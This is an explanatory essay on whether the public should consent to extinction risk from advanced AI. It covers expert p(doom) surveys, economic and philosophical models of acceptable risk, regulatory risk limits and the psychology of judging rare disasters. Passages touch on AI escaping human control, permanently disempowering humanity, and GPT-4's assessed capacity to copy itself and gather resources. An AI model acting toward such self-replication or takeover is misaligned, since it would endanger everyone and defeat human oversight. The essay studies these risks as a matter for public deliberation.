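# Public consent to extinction risk from AI: what surveys show, and whether people should be asked

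## The question and where it comes from

Public consent to extinction risk from AI raises the question of who may decide to take a risk that falls on everyone. Some people who build advanced AI say it could kill everyone. They keep building it, partly because they expect great benefits and partly because they think a rival would build it anyway. They have not asked the rest of humanity. Survey researchers have started to ask ordinary people whether they would take this gamble, and philosophers disagree about whether the answer should bind anyone.

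In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no. He then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5, and to the other leading AI companies.

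Häggström sees three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI system will cause disaster. The stakes are larger on both sides, since a widely useful technology may do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion people could die instead of four. And the driver asks permission, while Altman has asked very few, or perhaps none, of the people concerned. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show even more restraint than the driver, but the difference in stakes does not obviously support that conclusion. The passenger refuses so easily because five minutes are worth almost nothing to her. She might hesitate if the taxi were carrying a dying child to hospital, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases may well see its development that way.

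Häggström notes one precedent. Before the first test of a nuclear bomb, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but in their 1946 report, which came after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge of the test did not know, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

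### Terms

Extinction risk is the probability that an event or a technology kills every human. The people who warn of it mean "extinction" literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, for example, Nate Soares speaks of everyone on the planet dying. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. Catastrophic risk is the probability of a very large disaster short of extinction, and researchers differ widely on how large the disaster must be to count.

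P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that by "doom" some people mean extinction, some mean any existential catastrophe (a disaster from which humanity's prospects never recover), and some mean a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive. The feared cause is usually superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

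An acceptable risk is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person or an authority will accept for a stated benefit. The limit depends on the benefit. A taxi passenger accepts some small chance of dying on the road to get where she is going, but she would refuse an extra 1% chance of dying to save five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's own limit for the risk of extinction from AI their "Faust parameter."

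Researchers can look for such a limit by asking people what they would choose in a hypothetical case, which gives a stated preference, or by inferring it from what people do, which gives a revealed preference. What people do is a poor guide to the risk they accept. Neel Nanda works as a researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds AI, although he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His staying does not show that he accepts a 10% risk, because he says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowers the danger, as the Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Ordinary people's conduct is even harder to interpret. One person's decision to use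 or avoid a chatbot makes no noticeable difference to the odds, so it shows little beyond how much that person values the chatbot. Much of the evidence on public tolerance therefore consists of stated preferences, despite their weaknesses.

Consent requires more than a preference. Informed consent, the standard in medicine, is permission from a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. Collective consent is permission for a whole population through a procedure such as an election or referendum, and it binds those who disagree. Each passenger in the taxi can plausibly claim a veto. Häggström doubts that eight billion people could each have a veto over a technology, so he looks to collective consent.

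These terms let us separate three questions that are often confused in public debate: how likely people think disaster is, how much risk they would accept, and whether their acceptance would count as consent. Two passengers may agree that the jump carries a 1% risk and still disagree about making it. A third may agree to the jump because the driver assured her that the gap was narrow, but her agreement counts for little if he never looked. Similarly, a poll in which most people call AI dangerous doesn't show how much danger they would tolerate. And if a majority accepted a 1% risk in an online questionnaire, we would still need a further argument to show that anyone may impose that risk on the minority.

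### The odds, and who gives them

The risk from AI is not known in the way the taxi's 1% is, and there are only personal estimates of it. For some years the most quoted ones came from a survey of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the field. Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three wordings, which all asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the cause was simply future AI advances, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When the question added a limit of 100 years, the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4%. When the cause was human inability to control AI, the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent, because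 loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected even specialists' answers.

Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of the AI researchers they surveyed thought machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

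Several of their colleagues objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many of the questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how people would die. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at the research group AI Impacts, answered that it matters whether most researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. Dietterich also objected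 that most respondents had probably not analyzed the risk carefully. This objection is the hardest to answer, and it limits the results' value as evidence about AI. It matters less for an argument about consent, because experts asking for permission would have to disclose what they believe.

AI Impacts ran the newest round of the same survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, and the mean rose slightly to 18.3%. Across the three wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. About a tenth of those invited replied, and the analysis included 1,580 answers. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues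 from which AI Impacts invited researchers. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

Estimates for the nearer future come from two other groups. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), at the University of Queensland and MIT, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the results of this Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance of catastrophe under different scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or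 surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Who answered | What counts as the disaster | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
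| Experts, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Experts, superforecasters, public (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% / 70% / 35% |
| Delphi panel, no new safeguards (Saeri and colleagues) | For example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Late 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks |

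Saeri and colleagues thus count a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute lists damage on that scale under "major harm events", along with an accident that causes 50 deaths. A tenth of humanity is over 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi panel's death-toll threshold for a catastrophe. The same figure can also refer to different things, so a headline reporting "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be ambiguous. The AI researchers' 10% includes a future in which nobody dies but humans are permanently disempowered. The experts' 10% for 2100 excludes that future, includes a plague that most of humanity survives, and applies only if AI progress is rapid.

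Saeri and colleagues doubt that the harms their scale groups together are equally grave, since a permanent global dictatorship might belong with a hundred million deaths rather than one million. They describe their results as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. Neil Thompson of MIT, who worked on the study, nonetheless said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that people would consider risks of this size intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

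Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole possible range. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* runs from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists are unreliable, though. This one puts Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. Low estimates are fairly common among researchers. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

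Some critics refuse to put a number on the risk at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the Scripps News report that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. In the same report, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could manage the delicate physical work of making a deadly virus. Häggström judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages. He admits that others may contest this, and says companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

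### September 2026

In 2023 Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. But p(doom) remained insiders' slang until 8 September 2026. That day Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence,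 invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

Hubinger soon added that current models pose a "low" risk and that his fear concerns superintelligence. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the talk might be marketing before the two companies sold shares to the public. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports both remarks. It also quotes Coxon, who complained about who was making the decision and called the companies' final race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program).

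## How large a risk could be worth taking

### Expected deaths

A simple way to judge a gamble with everyone's lives is to multiply the number of people who could die by the probability that they will. Suppose a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 8 billion × 0.000001, or 8,000. Häggström, who works through this example, calls that "an awful lot of corpses" to build one product on, and nobody would approve a household appliance that was sure to kill that many people.

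Häggström still doesn't conclude that a one-in-a-million risk is always wrong to take. The calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, much like Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust such calculations. Following them literally would stop people from doing almost anything, because even crossing a street must carry some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. Häggström guesses that this chance is greater than one in 10³⁰.

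The expected loss of life is far larger if future people count as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10 quadrillion people could still live on this planet, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Under some of his estimates for a humanity that settles other galaxies, even a risk of one in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström therefore gives the 8,000 deaths great weight without treating them as decisive, and he bases his argument on people alive today.

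These doubts matter less at the odds people quote for extinction from AI. A 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths, and 1% is much larger than the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's argument suspect. Surgeons routinely discuss risks of that size with patients. A more serious problem is that the calculation leaves out what people might gain.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI on ways to make its models safer, weighed the gain against the risk informally in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?* In his original definition of the Faust parameter, the benefit was that everyone would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He hoped for answers ranging from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, to an explanation of consciousness. He confessed that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

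Häggström explains Aaronson's 2% differently, saying that so much else threatens humanity that the risk is worth taking in the hope that AI will save us. That idea is closer to Aaronson's next post on the subject, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which first corrected readers who had mistaken his Faust parameter for a forecast. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction at about 2% as well. He thought it about as likely, or even likelier, that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

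How much risk a person should accept depends on why they want AI. People who want it for its answers accept added risk to get them, and someone with little interest in the Riemann Hypothesis would presumably accept less than Aaronson. People who want AI as protection may be lowering the total risk. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out from other causes, and AI would halve it, then a person who cared only about survival should accept a risk from AI of up to about 5%. This limit depends heavily on the 10% figure. Aaronson puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even without AI, and names nuclear war, climate change and ecosystem collapse as possible causes. But a nuclear war or a ruined climate would probably leave survivors, so the risk of literal extinction that AI could reduce may be much smaller.

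Aaronson has since changed his view of the danger. In his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he conceded that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and wrote that "the least I can do is update". A higher estimate of the risk need not change his Faust parameter, but it is more likely to exceed it.

### Taking the risk again and again

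Häggström warns against applying the Faust parameter to one AI model at a time. If Altman is allowed to take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he can presumably take it again with GPT-6, and his competitors can do the same with each new version of Claude or Gemini. At 2% per release, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98^n, which is 82% after 10 releases and falls below one half at the 35th. Someone who would accept 2% for all 35 releases together could accept only about 0.06% for each.

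A forum essay, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, draws the stricter conclusion that humanity must start refusing such risks now. It argues that people who find one good reason to risk extinction will later find another, so any willingness to take the risk ends in near-certain extinction. It compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. (With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 80 million.) The essay makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for AI that prevents something worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny.

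One reader of the essay replied that success with AI is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it would bring lasting safety and end the gambles. On this view, a company has to compare one large risk now with what would happen otherwise, which may well be a competitor taking the same risk. But the same reader thought extinction from anything other than advanced AI vanishingly unlikely for decades, so they wanted governments and companies to work towards a global pause while researchers learn how to make AI safe.

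Building a superintelligence that was both safe and able to keep the world safe could end the series of gambles. This argument doesn't fit ordinary releases well, since no model so far has made the next one less risky to build. But the formula 0.98^n also wrongly treats the risk of each release as independent. If one model proves harmless, similar models are probably safer than we had feared, so a run of small upgrades is less dangerous than the formula implies, though a run of increasingly powerful models could be more dangerous.

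The hope that the gambles will end is a version of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad examined three arguments for the hypothesis and found none convincing. One is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, but its wisdom will catch up.

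### Weighing growth against extinction

Economists have a standard way of weighing money against the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones used it to ask how large a one-time risk of extinction from AI would be worth taking for much faster economic growth.

He starts with the value of a year of life. Estimates for the United States put the value of a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years she might have left. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

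Next he has to say how much extra wealth improves a life. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, written γ (gamma). The higher it is, the faster extra money loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. If a year of American life today scores 6, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, a second doubling raises it to 6.75, and no amount of wealth can raise it past 7.

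Jones then adds up these scores over the future. He assumes that 1% of people die each year and that people discount the future by a further 1% a year. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. At γ = 2 his formula gives a total of 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The gamble is worth taking if 341.7 times the chance of survival exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

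The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction for other assumptions.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the largest extinction risk worth taking, because Americans already have close to the most well-being that consumption can provide. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and each added year counts almost in full. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying.

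Jones finds the results for low risk aversion unappealing. When γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1 or below, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Such results are also sensitive to the assumed risk. In a simpler version of his model, AI brings 10% yearly growth but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. At γ = 1, people should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should switch the AI off at once. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up".

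The model is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for setting a limit. Two people with the same forecast and the same concern for others can reach very different limits if they disagree about how much a richer life is worth or whether AI will defeat disease. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to gamble than rich people do. The wealthy executives who are building AI should therefore be among the most cautious if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, as the model assumes. In reality, the owners of a successful AI company could gain far more than anyone else.

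Jones names other omissions. The model leaves out the possibility that a delay or spending on safety research might make AI safer. It also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity as no better than a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than the model suggests.

In the model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on what AI provides. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a long future for the sake of a limited gain. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would share the benefit.

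### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

A risk below someone's limit may still be foolish to take if a reasonable sum would reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much the United States should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

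How much a country should spend on reducing the risk depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's central case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk only to 0.67%. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. These calculations give no weight to future generations. When Jones added a modest concern for them to the central case, the amount rose to 29.5%.

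Nobody knows how much such spending would reduce the risk, so the figures for effectiveness are guesses. But Jones's conclusion that society is very likely spending too little doesn't depend on his central case being right. In about two thirds of his simulations, the best amount to spend was at least 1% of output a year.

### The case for hurrying

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes much more of the promise of longer life. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines is perfectly safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical advance in medicine everyone now alive will eventually die too.

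In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and the average would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

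At a 96% risk, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, even though everyone would very probably die immediately. A dangerous operation makes sense for Bostrom's heart patient because he has only months to live, but a patient with 40 good years ahead would probably refuse one that kills 96 people in 100.

Bostrom then builds more careful models of when to launch superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Unless the danger is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, and it achieves little if research is very slow. Giving less weight to distant years makes longer delays worthwhile in many cases. In many scenarios, Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is within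 reach, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today, and mostly only their own wellbeing, so it gives almost no weight to many people's wish that humanity continue. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he concedes in an exchange below the essay that this is a guess. A reader wrote there that they would "absolutely accept 1%" and seriously consider 20%.

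Bostrom is open about the limits of his analysis. The subtitle of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* restricts it to "existing people", and the preface to the forum version warns that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. Häggström finds this too convenient and holds Bostrom responsible for his choice of what to publish first. In the forum discussion, one defender answered that governments and voters rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is probably true, but the analysis also omits nearer concerns, such as a parent's hope for grandchildren.

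### The price of a year's delay

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the danger of launching a superintelligence with the danger that humanity dies out from some other cause while it waits. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and the risk of extinction from everything else is 0.1% a year. When the risk from AI is 10%, waiting a year removes one percentage point of risk and adds only 0.1. Once the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, another year would remove no more risk than it adds, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

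This model includes only extinction. People who also count ordinary deaths will accept less delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, and every death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points.

Most people probably do not count every death equally. In one online debate about pausing AI, a participant suggested that a year's delay is worth about 0.1% of existential risk, partly because people care more about their children's future than about defeating old age. Most of that 0.1% came from the chance that war or other upheaval during the delay would leave AI in worse hands. Without that danger, the participant's figure was 0.002%. An opponent guessed that common sense was closer to 1%. Neither had asked the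 public, and their figures differ by up to a factor of 500.

### Limits that institutions have set

Regulators of dangerous industries also set limits on risk, and theirs are far lower. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for people who live near a hazard such as a chemical plant. For workers in dangerous jobs, the limit is 1 in 1,000. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A 2% risk of extinction spread over ten years would give every person about a 1 in 500 chance of dying from it each year, which is 20 times the British limit for the public.

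Under the same regulator's separate limit for large accidents, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people should have a probability of less than 1 in 5,000 a year. If we extended that limit to 8 billion deaths and kept the expected number of deaths the same, the highest tolerable risk would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No regulator meant the limit to be extended that far, and Häggström's doubts about tiny probabilities apply fully at such odds.

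American and European aviation authorities expect aircraft makers to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner would happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and such an accident may not kill anyone. Engineers can support these claims by testing parts and studying past failures, but nobody has comparable evidence for superintelligence.

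Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could fairly say that these limits are too strict for AI, since a chemical plant offers its neighbours no comparable benefit. The duty to keep reducing a risk is harder to dismiss, because it applies however large the benefit is. Jones's work on spending also suggests that AI is far from the point where more effort to reduce the risk would be disproportionate.

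The closest precedent for a limit on extinction risk comes from the 1945 nuclear test, but the evidence for that limit is poor. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, is supposed to have said that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing him. The physicists' report on the danger doesn't include a probability like this. If Compton did set that limit, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Aaronson's 2% is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit.

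Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company released the model even though its technical report concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. The physicists could at least calculate how quickly a nuclear fireball would lose its heat, but Häggström doubts that anyone can yet build a useful mathematical model of the risk from superintelligence. When a reader asked for the calculation behind his own double-digit estimate, he replied that he could easily improvise one, but that it would only be decoration.

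## How people judge unlikely disasters from new technology

Few people answering a survey about AI will multiply a probability by a number of deaths, as Häggström and Jones do. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge the dangers of new technology, for much of that time with nuclear power in mind. They found some habits that make people fear unlikely disasters too much, and others that make people take very large disasters too lightly.

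### Chosen and unchosen risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to work out from accident statistics how much risk Americans accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that a society finds a tolerable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing death rates reveal that balance. For each activity he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he measured by what people spent on the activity or earned from it.

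Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing and hunting, as from those they do not choose, such as electricity supply. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. He counted about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of conventional generating capacity and used that figure as a benchmark for the safety of nuclear plants.

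The weak point is the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, objected that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information, rather than on the actual risks shown in accident records. A smoker who had never heard that cigarettes cause cancer had not accepted that risk in any useful sense. Being unable to afford to move away from a power station doesn't mean a family has accepted its risk, either.

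The factor of 1,000 is also doubtful because skiing differs from a power supply in more than choice. A skier feels in control, and a skiing accident rarely kills many people at once. Starr's figures do not separate the effects of these differences. Britain's safety regulator, by comparison, tolerates only ten times as much risk for workers in dangerous jobs as for people living near a plant. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk at all.

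In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants rated the risks or the benefits, then said whether the current risk of each activity was acceptable and, if not, how much safer it would have to be. They also rated each risk on nine qualities, including how voluntary, new and dreaded it was.

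The answers contradicted Starr's main assumption, that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. Participants thought most of the current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefits. But when they set the levels they would accept, they allowed more risk for greater benefits, as Starr had proposed, and were more lenient towards risks that were voluntary, familiar or under a person's own control. Seventy-six members of one civic group are a poor sample of a country, and they were describing hypothetical standards that they would never have to pay for.

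### Dread and unfamiliarity

The nine qualities tended to occur together, and two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences between risks. In later work, summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic found the same two dimensions with a longer list of hazards. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that people think are uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they hurt. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

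Nuclear power scored near the extreme on almost every quality. League members and a group of students both ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a panel of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. League members also thought nuclear power killed few people in an average year. Their estimate of about 20 deaths was one of the lowest on the list, but they thought a disastrous year could be about 100 times worse. They disagreed with the experts partly because they were thinking of that disastrous year.

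The 1978 list did not include AI. The method measures what participants think of a technology, so only their ratings could show whether superintelligence belongs beside nuclear power, as something new that could kill a great many people. People who use a chatbot every day may not find AI unfamiliar or dread it.

### Odds and numbers

Strong feelings can also make people insensitive to how likely a bad outcome is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001 as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical $20 loss or a hypothetical painful electric shock. The median answer for the $20 loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

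People who react to extinction as these participants reacted to the shock would give much the same answer to a 1% risk as to a 20% risk, fearing the smaller risk too much and the larger one too little. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a similar pattern in a game played for small sums of money. In each of 100 rounds, players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their winnings and barred them from earning more. They could pay to halve the risk for that round. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, so they went extinct more often than necessary. Fear may not explain this result, since the players had little money at stake.

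How people learn about a risk also affects how they judge it. They tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read a description of a gamble, but when they learn the odds by playing repeatedly, they act as if rare events were even rarer. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) review this research in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* and point out that nobody who can think about extinction has experienced it. If experience counts for more than description, decades without a catastrophe will reassure people more than they should.

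Maier and colleagues also describe an experiment by Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in which participants chose between two lotteries and a rare disaster could wipe out their earnings. Participants mostly avoided the riskier lottery when it was the only one that could end in disaster, even if it was the better bet, but mostly preferred it when both could, even if it was the worse bet. The same people might therefore refuse a gamble on AI if the alternative were safe, but take it if they believed that a rival company or a nuclear war could kill them anyway.

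People can also be insensitive to the number of victims, a problem called scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how high the risk of everyone on Earth dying this century would have to be before reducing it should be society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among participants who first answered the same question about a city of one million people, the median for all of humanity was 9.5%.

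Thinking about the city first made the scale of extinction easier to see, but a threshold of 9.5% is still very high. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, so someone who cared only about expected deaths would set a threshold 8,000 times lower for humanity than for the city. If that person's threshold for humanity were 9.5%, even the certain destruction of the city would not take priority. The lower threshold also had no detectable effect on how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

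People probably fear new, dreaded and vivid dangers too much when the probability is low. In a 1970s study of 41 causes of death, participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, which actually killed roughly 15 times as many. But people probably worry too little about dangers that have no precedent or would have billions of victims. Extinction from AI fits both descriptions. Maier and colleagues concluded from their review that it is very difficult to predict whether people will be too bold or too cautious about extinction.

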